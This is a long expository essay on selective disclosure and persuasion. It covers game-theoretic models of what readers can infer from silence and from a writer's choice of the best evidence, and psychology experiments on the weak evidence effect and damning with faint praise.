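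*Random Disclosure Costs*, by the same economists, gives a reason to expect the equilibrium with the least disclosure. If readers judge silence more favorably in another equilibrium, all the writers who would benefit can ask the reader to interpret their silence that way. The request is credible because exactly those writers would make it. If this argument determines the equilibrium, higher costs always mean less disclosure, so it would be rash to conclude that making disclosure harder makes people more open.

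### When several readings of silence are rational

When the reader can only say yes or no, silence can be ambiguous even if the writer certainly has the evidence and can show it without spending money or effort. For instance, the council voting on a lease could rationally approve or reject memos without certificates. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) describes all the possibilities for a writer who can make any true statement, precise or vague.

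Suppose the council approves buses with an expected score of at least 0.6. Titova and Zhang show that a division of scores into approved and rejected is an equilibrium outcome if the council approves every bus it would approve with full information and the average score in each group justifies the council's decision. The first condition is needed because the analyst would otherwise prove the score. So the council could approve only scores above 0.6, but it could also approve all scores above 0.4, or above 0.2, since scores above 0.2 average exactly 0.6. If the cutoff is 0.2, every analyst who gets a lease can say "at least 0.2", much as the seller of the bundle could say "at least 0.5".

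Some equilibria are odd. In one, the council approves any bus whose analyst states that the score is "either below 0.15 or at least 0.6", because those scores average slightly over 0.6. It therefore leases the worst buses and rejects the middling ones. An analyst whose bus scores 0.4 can't truthfully make that statement, and the council treats any other vague statement as skeptically as it can. No real council would settle on such a rule, so the equilibrium conditions rule out too little to predict how a given council will read a given memo.

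Titova and Zhang also compare this writer with one who commits to a disclosure plan in advance, such as the prosecutor whose investigation pointed to guilt for three in seven innocent defendants. A prosecutor who already knows that a defendant is innocent has no reason to stop at three in seven and would use the persuasive message every time. So if guilt and innocence are the only two possibilities, a prosecutor without commitment convicts only the guilty 30%. But if cases vary continuously in strength, the prosecutor can give the same report for the strong cases and the best of the weak ones, using a cutoff in strength instead of chance to decide which weak cases to include. Titova and Zhang prove that in this setting, with two possible decisions, some equilibrium gives the writer as much as commitment would. Someone who only chooses how precisely to report an investigation can therefore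 have much of the power of someone who designs one.

In both of these cases, the writer is happy to be recognized as good. Ali and colleagues, in *From Design to Disclosure*, instead study settings where the writer never gains from revealing everything. They also assume that every vague statement has a worst interpretation that would discourage the writer from making it, and that small changes in belief don't cause jumps in the reader's payoffs. They prove that, under these conditions, disclosure can produce, at least approximately, every combination of payoffs that any way of informing the reader could produce.

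The buyer who faces a monopolist shows how wide the range is. Let the buyer's valuation of a product be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, equally likely, and let the product cost nothing to make. Each of the following is an equilibrium:

| What buyers disclose | Price | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Their exact valuation | Equal to the valuation | 0 dollars |
| Nothing | 50 dollars | 12.50 dollars |
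| Whether the valuation is below 50 | 25 dollars if below, 50 if not | 15.63 dollars |

In both equilibria, the seller assumes the highest valuation consistent with any unexpected statement, so no buyer gains by deviating. Silence would lead the seller to charge 100 dollars in the first equilibrium, but the seller learns nothing from silence in the second. Ali and colleagues apply the result to whether insurers should be allowed to use genetic information that customers volunteer. Allowing it could leave customers better or worse off than banning it, depending on which equilibrium the market reaches.

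### Can a reader do the reasoning at all?

Up to this point, the reader has had a manageable list of possible writers and time to do the sums. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, a post from March 2020, Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, argued that the reasoning may be impossible to carry out. *Filtered evidence*, as LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* page defines it, is evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. To allow for the filtering, a Bayesian listener needs beliefs about how the speaker chooses what to say. Demski's argument makes three assumptions about such a listener:

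- The listener gives some probability, however small, to the speaker reciting any list of statements that a computer program could generate.
- The listener trusts the speaker to omit things but never to lie, and so is certain of anything the speaker claims.
- The listener never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

Now suppose the speaker recites, one after another, all the theorems that follow from the standard axioms of arithmetic. A program could generate that list, so the listener gave some probability at the start to the speaker reciting it. That probability grows as the recital continues and eventually passes, say, 60%. From then on, the listener thinks it at least 60% likely that the speaker will claim any given theorem sooner or later. Because the listener trusts the speaker, they must also give the theorem itself a probability of at least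 60%, and its negation at most 40%. A program that computed the listener's beliefs could therefore separate the provable statements of arithmetic from the refutable ones by checking which side of 50% they fall on. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for all statements, so no program can compute the listener's beliefs, even though the speaker is following a simple rule and the listener can predict the next statement.

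The argument is valid, so whether it applies to someone reading a rationale depends on its assumptions. The second assumption can be relaxed considerably. If the listener trusts each claim at 99% instead of 100%, they must still give the theorems a probability of at least 59%, and the proof holds. As the listener becomes sure of what the speaker is doing, they can avoid the conclusion only by giving some claims from a mostly trusted speaker at most a 50% chance of being true.

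The first assumption is much less realistic here, because it requires a speaker who might go on forever and a listener who rules out no computable pattern. A council with a three-reason memo drawn from ten findings has only 120 possible selections to consider, and could go through them by hand. If the council considers only some of the rules the analyst might be following, it may miss the actual one. But that would be an ordinary mistake about the analyst, which is a different problem from a calculation that no computer could finish.

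The argument also depends on the Bayesian requirement that a listener's probabilities immediately reflect everything a hypothesis implies. If a hypothesis implies that the speaker will one day claim a certain theorem, the probabilities must account for that even if working out the implication would take a thousand years. People instead revise their beliefs as they notice consequences. Someone who does that can have computable beliefs, but those beliefs will be inconsistent in ways the person hasn't yet discovered. Demski's result therefore rules out an exact method that would work for every possible speaker, but it doesn't prevent a council from estimating how likely it is that the analyst tested the buses in January.

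## What can a rational reader learn when only the best reasons are shown?

When an analyst has ten findings and a memo has room for only three reasons, the council can't treat the omissions as a sign of bad news, because seven findings would be left out whatever they showed. To judge the memo, the council has to ask how good the best three of ten findings would look if the buses were bad.

### Why the writer shows the K best

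In the version of Milgrom's model where the salesman can report only K of N pieces of data, the buyer in equilibrium accepts each reported item as it stands and assumes that every hidden item is no better than the worst reported one. If the salesman reports fewer than K items, the buyer assumes that all the hidden items are as bad as they could be.

If the council reads memos this way, the analyst always gains by replacing a reason in the memo with a better hidden one, because the visible evidence becomes stronger. Replacing the weakest reason also raises the council's limit on how good the hidden findings can be. Leaving a space empty never helps. So the analyst reports the K best findings, and the council is right to assume that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. The argument requires that better findings be relatively more common when the truth is better, and that the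 findings be independent given the truth.

This reader is less harsh than the one in the unraveling argument because they weigh every possibility for the hidden findings, including that some are nearly as good as those in the memo.

Farina and colleagues prove that the same equilibrium exists when findings come in a few grades and the writer knows both the truth and the evidence. But other equilibria also exist, because even a bad case can yield top-grade findings, so the writer can't prove the truth. For example, readers might believe that anyone who shows evidence has a bad case. Then nobody shows any, and nothing corrects the belief. Farina and colleagues exclude such equilibria by requiring that readers respond more favorably to better evidence, which leaves only the outcome in which the writer shows the K best findings. That requirement seems mild, and average responses in their experiment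 met it in 90% of comparisons.

### The arithmetic with one reason

In that experiment, the truth is the color of an urn, which is equally likely to be red or yellow. Each ball in the urn carries a letter from A to D. The sender draws N balls, replacing each one before drawing the next, and wants the receiver to believe that the urn is red. The red urn can stand for a good case for the lease, the yellow urn for a bad one, and the balls for findings.

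| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good case | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Bad case | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

Suppose the memo has room for one finding (K = 1), and it's an A. If the analyst had only one finding, the probability of a good case is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82.

If the analyst had ten findings, an A in the memo means only that at least one of the ten was an A. In a good case, each finding has a 55% chance of not being an A, so the chance of at least one A is 1 − 0.55¹⁰ = 0.997. In a bad case, it's 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651. The probability of a good case is therefore 0.997 / (0.997 + 0.651) = 0.60. With 50 findings, the chance of at least one A is 0.995 even in a bad case, so the council learns almost nothing from seeing one, and the probability of a good case is 1 / (1 + 0.995) = 0.50.

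Suppose the memo shows a B. A single B is mildly favorable, since good cases yield it 25% of the time and bad cases 20%. If the analyst had only one finding, the B raises the probability of a good case from 0.50 to 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56.

If the analyst had ten, a B in the memo means that none of them was an A and at least one was a B. The chance of this is the chance that all ten are B or worse, minus the chance that all ten are C or worse:

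- In a good case, it is 0.55¹⁰ − 0.30¹⁰ = 0.0025.
- In a bad case, it is 0.90¹⁰ − 0.70¹⁰ = 0.3204.

The probability of a good case is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.3204), or about 0.008. The finding favors the lease, but knowing it is the best of ten makes a good case very unlikely. Nearly all of the drop comes from learning that there was no A.

A reader can trust the evidence shown too much or too little. Someone who sees an A from a pool of ten and takes it at face value puts the probability of a good case at 0.82, when it should be 0.60. Assuming that the other nine were all Ds is a much larger mistake, because it puts the odds of a good case at 4.5 × (10/45)⁹, or about six in a million. Participants in the experiment adjusted their estimates in the right direction as N grew, but not far enough.

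More space makes the memo more convincing, but three As are weaker evidence when the analyst had more findings to choose from. They raise the probability of a good case to 0.99 if the analyst had three findings, 0.93 if there were ten, and only 0.53 if there were 50. This is because bad cases yield three or more As 7% of the time with ten findings and 89% of the time with 50.

### Does a larger pool help or hurt?

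Any one memo becomes less convincing as N grows, but the reader isn't necessarily worse off overall. To measure the overall effect, Farina and colleagues use *informativeness*, the correlation between the truth and the reader's response, and prove three results about it.

1. With N fixed, a larger K makes the memo more informative. A reader who sees the best three findings can always ignore two of them, so can do at least as well as a reader who sees only the best one. With ten findings, informativeness is 0.45 if the memo has room for one and 0.85 if it has room for three.
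2. If the writer can show everything (K = N), more evidence makes the memo more informative. It simply gives the reader a larger sample.
3. With K fixed, informativeness falls to zero as N grows. With enough findings, even a bad case fills the memo with As. But it may rise before it falls.

The rise is surprising. The table shows the calculation for a single reason, assuming the reader responds with the correct probability. In that case, the square of informativeness is half the sum of (g − b)² / (g + b) over the four grades, where g and b are the chances of seeing that grade in a good case and a bad case, respectively.

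| Findings (N) | Good cases that show an A | Bad cases that show an A | Belief after an A | Belief after a B | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 70% | 19% | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 91% | 34% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 0.60 | 0.008 | 0.45 |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 99.5% | 0.50 | nearly 0 | 0.05 |

Having more findings to choose from has two opposing effects. A writer with a bad case is more likely to have an A, so the reader learns less from an A. Farina and colleagues call this the *imitation effect*. A writer with a good case is also more likely to have an A, so anything less becomes a stronger sign of a bad case. They call this the *revelation effect*.

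The revelation effect is stronger as the number of findings, N, rises from one to four. Over half of good cases fail to produce an A from a single finding, but only 9% fail with four. By N = 10 the imitation effect is stronger, and by N = 50 almost every memo has an A, so the absence of one can rarely reveal anything. When a memo has room for three reasons, informativeness rises from 0.70 at N = 3 to 0.85 at N = 10, then falls to 0.24 at N = 50.

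Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, studied a party who can verifiably disclose some but not all of its information. They showed that rules limiting its choice of what to disclose can make the disclosure more informative, so a reader may want the writer to have less choice. In their model, as Farina and colleagues describe it, each piece of evidence is either favorable or unfavorable, and the sender can show one piece.

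Two examples in that setting suggest when letting the writer choose helps the reader. In the first, favorable findings are hard to get, with a 50% chance in a good case and a 10% chance in a bad one. Letting the writer choose the better of two findings raises informativeness from 0.44 to 0.56. In the second, favorable findings are easy to get, with chances of 90% and 50%. Informativeness again starts at 0.44, but choosing from two lowers it to 0.36, because the writer can now show a favorable finding in three quarters of bad cases. A reader therefore has less reason to worry about selection when favorable findings are hard to get.

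### When the best figure is better than a random one

In the urn example, the letter A is the highest possible result, so once both kinds of case can reach it, the reader can't tell them apart. Measurements often have no upper limit, and selection can then work quite differently.

In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) asked whether a decision maker learns more from the highest figures in a large pool or from the same number of random ones. In the simplest version, each figure is the true value plus random error, and the decision maker sees only one.

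Suppose the analyst measures the saving on running costs on ten routes. Each figure equals the true saving plus a random error, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the ten overstates the true saving by 7.7 points on average. A council that knows it is seeing the highest of ten figures can subtract 7.7 points, which leaves an error with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. This corrected figure is more accurate than one from a randomly chosen route, but less accurate than the average of all ten, whose error has a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

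The reason is that the best of ten normal draws varies less than a single draw does. The opposite is true if luck follows an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, because the highest figure is sometimes far above the rest. If each route still has a standard deviation of 5, the best of ten has a standard deviation of 6.2, and the council would prefer a random route.

Di Tillio and colleagues give the exact condition for when a larger pool helps a reader who sees a single figure. Let F(x) be the probability that luck is at most x. If the logarithm of −log F(x) is a concave function of x, a larger pool helps the reader, whatever their precise stakes in getting the answer right. If it is convex, a larger pool hurts. A larger pool therefore helps when luck follows a normal or logistic distribution and hurts when it follows an exponential one. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary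 case, where the function is a straight line. Choosing the best of a larger pool then only adds a constant to the figure, so a reader who knows the size of the pool is neither helped nor hurt. For several figures, they give a similar but stricter condition.

Some distributions meet neither condition, and the effect then depends on which mistake the reader fears more. If every amount of luck within fixed limits is equally likely, selection helps a council that mainly wants to avoid leasing bad buses and hurts one that mainly wants to avoid turning down good ones.

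As the pool grows without limit, a reader can eventually learn the truth exactly from a single normally distributed figure, although Di Tillio and colleagues note in a 2017 version that this happens extremely slowly. In the urn example, the reader of a memo from an unlimited pool learns nothing. The results differ because the urn has a highest possible value and the normal distribution does not. The best of many normal draws keeps rising as the pool grows, and the better bus stays ahead by the same margin.

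Most reasons in a rationale seem closer to the urn example. A reader can usually tell a strong reason from a weak one, but can't measure strength finely enough to notice that the best of 50 reasons is slightly weaker than the best a good case would have produced. The normal-distribution example applies better to a memo that reports a number, and only if the reader knows how many numbers the analyst chose from.

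### When the reader doesn't know the size of the pool

Usually the reader doesn't know N. Milgrom suggested treating it as random and unverifiable but left the idea for others. Farina and colleagues work through a simple case with two possible truths, two grades of evidence and room for one item. They find that their main results about changes in N and K still hold.

The reader's beliefs do change, though. Suppose the council thinks the analyst is equally likely to have had one finding or ten, and the memo shows a B. The chance of that is 12.6% in a good case and 26.0% in a bad one, so the probability of a good case is 0.33. If the council knew the number of findings, the probability would be 0.56 for one finding and 0.008 for ten. As with the failed recorders, an honest analyst with little evidence is believed less than the evidence warrants.

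The 2017 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* finds that uncertainty about the extent of selection tends to harm the reader, and the Gumbel case shows why. A reader who knows that a figure is the best of ten can subtract a constant and lose nothing. If the figure might instead have been picked at random, the reader has to guess whether to subtract 1.8 standard deviations or make no correction.

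Being wrong about selection doesn't always harm the reader, however. Suppose luck is symmetric, the council is undecided beforehand, and either mistake would be equally bad. Suppose also that with one random figure, the council wrongly approves 20% of bad buses and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. If the analyst secretly reports the better of two figures, the council approves 36% of the bad buses but rejects only 4% of the good ones. The two error rates still add up to 40%, so the council does as well as before. This holds for any symmetric luck, but only when the analyst picks from two figures.

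If there is no cap on how much the writer can show, a long list of nothing but As would look suspicious, because even a good case yields an A less than half the time. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, the sender therefore drops observations until the rest look like a natural sample from a better case. Suppose an analyst has a bad case and 200 findings in the expected proportions: 20 As, 40 Bs, 50 Cs and 90 Ds. The analyst can keep all the As, 11 Bs, 9 Cs and 4 Ds, which gives 44 findings in almost exactly the proportions of a good case. A council that doesn't know how many findings there were can't distinguish this from an honest report of 44. The number of As limits the imitation, because the analyst can't make more of them.

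*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies a writer with less freedom. A hedge fund manager shows investors the fund's early trading record and can choose where the record starts, but can't cut weeks out of the middle. Investors don't know when trading began, so a record of any length might leave out earlier bad weeks. In equilibrium, some managers include early losses that they could have cut. If every manager with a poor record showed nothing, an empty record would look terrible, and a manager whose record was only slightly poor would do better to show all of it. This argument relies on investors treating an unexpected disclosure as the complete record.

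In both models, even a writer who doesn't care about candor includes some unfavorable evidence. A few drawbacks in a rationale are therefore a weak sign that the writer has reported everything.

### Writers who keep looking

So far the writer has had a fixed pool of evidence, but some writers can privately add to theirs. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* gives the example of drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run others after approval without registering them. The paper also cites a finding that only about 41% of 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to send results to the US regulator met the one-year deadline.

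In the model, the writer first runs a public test and can then run more in private, up to a limit that only the writer knows. In an example adapted from the paper, the writer is an analyst who wants a council to lease as many buses as possible. The council leases none if the probability that the buses are good is below one third, two if it is at least one third but below two thirds, and three if it is two thirds or higher. The prior probability is 50%. If the analyst could promise to run only one test, the analyst's best choice would be a test that leaves the council's estimate at one third half the time and at two thirds the other half. The council would then lease 2.5 buses on average, compared with 1.5 if the test always revealed the truth.

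Suppose the public result is the worse one, so the council puts the probability that the buses are good at one third and is about to lease two. The analyst would like to run a decisive test in private and report it only if the buses are good, because a good result could raise the number of leases to three and a bad one could be hidden. But the council knows this too. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the analyst ran such a test, hearing nothing more lowers its estimate from one third to one fifth, and it leases no buses. Even a slight suspicion would lower the estimate below one third.

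The paper calls a belief *credible* if the writer could not gain by proving any of the possibilities the belief leaves open. The belief of one third is not credible, because proving that the buses are good would bring an extra lease. If the writer's ideal public test produces only credible beliefs, then in settings like this one there is an equilibrium in which the writer does as well as under that test, despite having the power to run secret tests. Otherwise, for some opinions the reader might hold about the writer's capacity, the writer does worse than the ideal in every equilibrium.

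If the reader knows exactly how many extra tests the writer can run, the problem disappears, because the writer can run that many worthless tests and publish every result to prove that nothing is hidden. It's hard to see how someone who thinks up reasons could do the same, since nobody can show that they couldn't have thought of more.

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a case where all testing is private and reach a conclusion more favorable to the writer. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer adopts it if the buyer believes it is at least 75% likely to be good. The seller repeats one test as many times as possible and shows a single pass if there is one. Good products always pass. The number of tests is random, and the buyer knows only its distribution.

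If the seller can run exactly one test, the seller's best test passes a third of bad products, and a pass means a 75% chance that the product is good. If the seller can run two tests on average, a bad product has more chances to pass, so the seller needs a stricter test that passes only a fifth of bad products each time. If that test were run only once, a pass would mean an 83% chance that the product is good, but the buyer allows for hidden failures and arrives at 75%. With ten tests on average, the test must pass only one bad product in 21 each time, and a pass from a single run would mean a 95% chance. In each case the buyer adopts two thirds of products, the same share as if the seller had promised to run one test and publish the result.

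The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Arieli and Stewart's main result lets the buyer believe anything after an unexpected disclosure, even something the evidence rules out. When they require beliefs to fit the evidence, their result needs a further condition. If the seller wants the same thing whatever the truth, that condition amounts to credibility. A yes-or-no decision like the buyer's meets it, because a seller who has won approval has nothing more to gain. Secret searching does more damage to a writer whose reader can respond by degrees rather than only yes or no.

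### An author with many candidate reasons

In Arieli and Stewart's example, the seller chooses how strict the test is. An author looking for reasons mostly has to use whatever reasons turn up, and often only effort limits the search.

Suppose the author in the urn example can show only one reason. The author's payoff is the reader's belief that the case is good, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus 0.02 for each candidate reason examined. Suppose also that readers expect authors to search until they find an A, and treat anything less as proof of a bad case. An author without an A then has at least a 10% chance of finding one with the next candidate, which would raise the reader's belief from 0 to 0.5. Examining that candidate adds at least 0.05 to the expected payoff and subtracts only 0.02, so the author keeps searching. Every author ends up with an A, so readers correctly learn nothing from it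 and their belief stays at 50%. On average, the author examines about six candidates, which lowers the payoff by 0.12.

Di Tillio and colleagues describe the same trap as a "rat race". In the Gumbel case, a researcher who pays to collect more figures gains nothing once the reader allows for the larger pool, so the researcher would be better off making a binding promise not to collect them. If searching were expensive enough, some authors would give up without an A, and readers could again learn something from an A. So a reason loses value as reasons of its kind become easier to find, even if it is true and the reader can check it.

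An author who can easily search through many reasons can still persuade a rational reader with one that a bad case would hardly ever supply. Suppose the reader starts out 50% confident that the case is good and thinks the author went through 50 candidate reasons. One reason can raise that confidence to 80% only if a bad case has at most a 25% chance of yielding at least one reason that strong in 50 tries. Each candidate in a bad case can then have at most a 0.6% chance of being that strong, compared with 10% for an A from the urn.

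## When does a weak reason in favor count against the conclusion?

Suppose a pupil applies to study mathematics at university, and the mathematics teacher's reference says only that the pupil has good handwriting. Most people would think less of the applicant, even though good handwriting is not a drawback, because a teacher with something better to say would have said it. This is called damning with faint praise. A B counted against the lease for the same reason, once the council knew it was the best of ten findings.

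Psychologists use the term *weak evidence effect* for any case in which a weakly favorable argument lowers belief in the conclusion it supports. They disagree about the cause. Readers may infer that a persuader with a better argument would have used it, in which case the effect can be rational and should depend on who is speaking. Or a poor argument may simply distract people from better ones, which would make the effect a mistake, and the source shouldn't matter.

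### The tax credit and the spoiled milk

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported five experiments on the effect in 2011. A Brown University press release (2011) describes one question, in which participants estimated how likely it was that hybrid and electric cars would make up a fifth of the US fleet by 2025. Some first read that the Senate had passed a bill giving buyers a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates than those who didn't read about it, although a separate group judged the credit to be evidence in favor.

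In two of the experiments, participants could take 10 dollars for certain or receive 30 dollars only if a predicted event happened. *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''* (Scharfenberg, 2011) reports that 98 people took part in a version about the House of Representatives about a month before the 2010 US midterm elections. Those who read that a Republican candidate in Colorado had won a newspaper's endorsement were less willing to bet on a Republican takeover. In another scenario, people were less willing to bet that milk would spoil if they had read that the fridge lost power for 30 minutes.

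Fernbach and colleagues think that people given a cause reason forward from it and neglect other causes. For example, someone asked only about electric cars might think of fuel prices or cheaper batteries, but someone who has just read about a $250 credit thinks about the credit and finds it unimpressive.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, several readers objected that the participants might have been right. People usually offer their best evidence, so weak evidence suggests there is nothing stronger. According to the paper's abstract, its second experiment ruled out this explanation. The milk question also counts against it, because someone who mentions a power cut isn't trying to persuade anyone about milk. Neglect of other causes therefore probably explains some of these results, but readers can still reason about a persuader's choice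 of evidence when someone is trying to persuade them.

### Why it matters what the teacher knows

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested a case where there is one. They treat the omission as a piece of evidence in its own right. Let h be the hypothesis that the applicant is good at mathematics, and n the event that the letter doesn't mention mathematical ability. By Bayes' rule,

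P(h | n) = P(h) × P(n | h) / P(n).

The omission lowers belief in h whenever P(n | h) is less than P(n | not h), that is, whenever the writer would omit the subject less often for a good mathematician than for a poor one. A well-disposed teacher who won't lie fits this description. Suppose such a teacher omits mathematical ability from 10% of letters for good mathematicians and 60% of letters for poor ones. If an applicant had a 60% chance of being good, the omission lowers that chance to 20%. A personal tutor who rarely sees the pupil might omit it from 80% of letters for good mathematicians and 90% for poor ones, in which case the omission lowers the chance only to 57%.

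In the experiment, 95 Cardiff undergraduates read a fictional pupil's application for a mathematics degree and rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him. They then read a reference and rated him again. The weak argument was that the pupil was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". It lowered ratings when it came from the mathematics teacher, but had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met the pupil once a term. If the teacher had first praised his mathematical ability at length, the weak argument raised ratings slightly, since readers already knew that the teacher thought he was good at mathematics.

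The omission account predicts the difference between teacher and tutor, but the evidence for that difference is modest, because it reached significance only on a one-tailed test. Harris and colleagues also asked participants how likely the writer was to omit mathematical ability in each case. Only four of the 62 who had read just the weak argument gave answers that ruled out a faint praise effect, and none of the four showed one. But that means nearly all the tutor's readers gave answers that predicted some drop, and as a group they showed no reliable drop. The condition gives the direction of the change, and the size depends on how far apart the two probabilities are. *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) later presented the account as a general framework for when faint praise should backfire.

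### A listener who works backwards

The handwriting letter leaves out one obvious subject, but a persuader often has to choose among many true arguments of different strengths. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, model that choice with the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener interprets a statement by considering why a speaker would choose it. Below, u is the argument, w is the true state of the world, w* is the state the speaker wants the listener to believe in, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

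1. The *literal listener*, L0, takes the argument at face value. This listener rules out every state in which u would be false and keeps the prior odds among the rest:

   P_L0(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true in w, and 0 otherwise.

2. The *speaker* imagines addressing the literal listener and weighs truth against persuasion:

   P_S(u | w, w*) ∝ exp{α [ln P_L0(w | u) + β ln P_L0(w* | u)]}.

The first term in the brackets is larger for arguments that bring the listener closer to the truth, and the second is larger for arguments that bring the listener closer to the speaker's goal. The parameter β is the weight on persuasion, so a speaker with β = 0 only wants to inform. The parameter α is how reliably the speaker picks the highest-scoring argument.

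3. The *pragmatic listener*, L1, knows how the speaker chooses and works backwards with Bayes' rule:

   P_L1(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w, w*, β) × P(w).

A weak argument can count against its conclusion because speakers tend to choose the strongest argument they have. If the conclusion is true, a stronger argument is usually available, so the speaker seldom uses the weak one. A speaker may therefore be more likely to give a weak argument when the conclusion is false and there is nothing better to offer, even though the argument's content supports the conclusion.

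In a small example from a computer-checked version of the model in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, a speaker has three sticks of different whole-number lengths from 1 to 5. The speaker shows one of them to convince a listener that the three average more than 3. Four of the ten possible sets do, so the prior is 40%. Six of the sets include the 4, and three of those average more than 3, so a literal listener who sees the 4 goes up to 50%.

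When α is 1 and β is 2, the truth term drops out because every stick the speaker can show is equally informative about which set it came from. The speaker's chance of showing a stick is therefore proportional to the square of the literal listener's belief after seeing it. That belief is 1/6 for the 1, 1/3 for the 2 or the 3, 1/2 for the 4 and 2/3 for the 5. A speaker holding 1, 2 and 4 shows the 4 in 64% of cases. This falls to 31% for a speaker holding 3, 4 and 5, who can also show the 5, which is stronger evidence. Across the six sets that contain the 4, the pragmatic listener's belief after seeing it is 35%, which is below the prior.

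| Weight on persuasion (β) | Belief after the 4 | Belief after the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 42% | 62% |
| 2 | 35% | 61% |
| Very large | 0% | 67% |

When β is 1, the 4 still helps the speaker a little, so some bias is not enough to make a weak argument backfire. When β is very large, the speaker always shows the longest stick, so showing the 4 means there is no 5, and no set without a 5 averages more than 3.

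### The Stick Contest

Barnett and colleagues tested the model with a game they call the Stick Contest. There are five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. Two contestants can see all five, and each shows one to a judge. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is above 5 inches, and the other if the judge decides it is below. Participants have no prior opinions about sticks, and they can see exactly how strong each piece of evidence is, which is rarely true in a jury trial or policy debate.

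The 723 participants first looked at an example set with lengths 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 and said which stick each contestant would show. Then they acted as the judge, seeing a stick from one contestant and marking their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. The weakest evidence was a 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", or a 4-inch stick from the one arguing for "shorter".

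In the first task, 485 participants (67%) expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw weak evidence, they moved against the contestant, to an average of 34.7. The other 238 didn't move on average (50.1). An earlier sample of 708 people gave much the same result, with an average of 37.5 among those who expected the strongest stick. One judge explained that "the blue would have shown a longer one if it was there". Some of those who expected a weaker stick thought a contestant would avoid extremes to seem trustworthy.

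Neither group quite matched an ideal listener. If each stick is equally likely to be any length from 1 to 9 inches and the longest is 6, the chance that the average is above 5 is only about 4%. The first group lowered its estimate, but not nearly that far. A judge who thinks the 6-inch stick was chosen at random should go up to about 58%, but the second group stayed at 50%. The best-fitting version of the model allows for this by lowering all answers by about 11 points. The 15-point gap between the groups is therefore a better measure of how much expectations about the speaker matter than the distance from the first group's 34.7% to 50%.

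The experiment didn't assign people to expect strong or weak sticks, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since 86% of the second group passed a strict consistency check, compared with 89% of the first. A more serious limitation is that everyone had to think about the contestants' choices just before judging. Readers without this prompt may reason this way less often, and Barnett and colleagues don't claim people do it spontaneously.

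### Explanations that leave out the speaker

Barnett and colleagues compared their model with *anchor-and-adjust* models, in which the listener doesn't reason about the speaker. In these, the new belief is the old belief plus η × (s − R), where s is the strength of the evidence, R is a reference point and η is the size of the adjustment. If R is neutral, favorable evidence can't lower belief. If R is higher, it acts as a minimum acceptable strength, and favorable evidence weaker than R lowers belief.

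| Model | Log likelihood (higher is better) | WAIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor-and-adjust, neutral reference point | −28.1 | 57.7 |
| Anchor-and-adjust, minimum acceptable strength | 8.2 | −13.3 |
| Pragmatic listener, same for everyone | 8.1 | −13.3 |
| Pragmatic or literal listener, depending on the stick expected | 12.0 | −16.4 |

WAIC measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for complexity. The last model has the best score, but not by much, given that each score has a standard error of about 9. The two middle models fit equally well, so we can't distinguish a suspicious listener from one with a high bar using the average responses alone. But participants' answers as judges depended on which stick they had expected, and this separates the two explanations because an ordinary anchor-and-adjust model doesn't predict it. However, Barnett and colleagues didn't test a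 version in which the bar varied with the expected stick.

Such a version might not be much of a rival anyway. McKenzie, Lee and Chen, who proposed the minimum acceptable strength in 2002, found that the bar is high because people know that the arguments come from an interested party. Harris and colleagues point out that the listener implicitly thinks that if this is the best the speaker can do, the other side is probably right. This is close to the pragmatic listener's reasoning, but it uses a rule of thumb instead of a calculation.

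The theory that people neglect other causes explains these two studies less well. The teacher and the tutor wrote the same words, and both groups of judges saw the same sticks, so the theory can't explain why the responses differed. It is still the better explanation for the milk case.

Another possibility is that people average the strength of the arguments they hear. *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) found some support for this in four experiments. Readers rated a new railroad route 3.75 out of 5 when the only argument was that it would save 30 minutes. The rating fell to 3.47 when the text also mentioned a quieter ride, fewer curves and less vibration. In a similar experiment on renovating a cultural center, adding weak arguments raised support from 3.88 to 4.22, perhaps because readers didn't find those arguments much weaker than the strong one. When the experimenters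 varied the strength of the extra arguments directly, moderate arguments increased support and weak ones reduced it.

Averaging conflicts with the mathematics applicant's ratings, which rose when punctuality followed strong praise. Reasoning about selection could also explain the railroad result. Someone who reads only about the 30 minutes might assume that the route has other large benefits, and the extra arguments suggest that it doesn't. None of the experiments included a group that read no arguments, so they can't show whether weak arguments alone would have lowered support.

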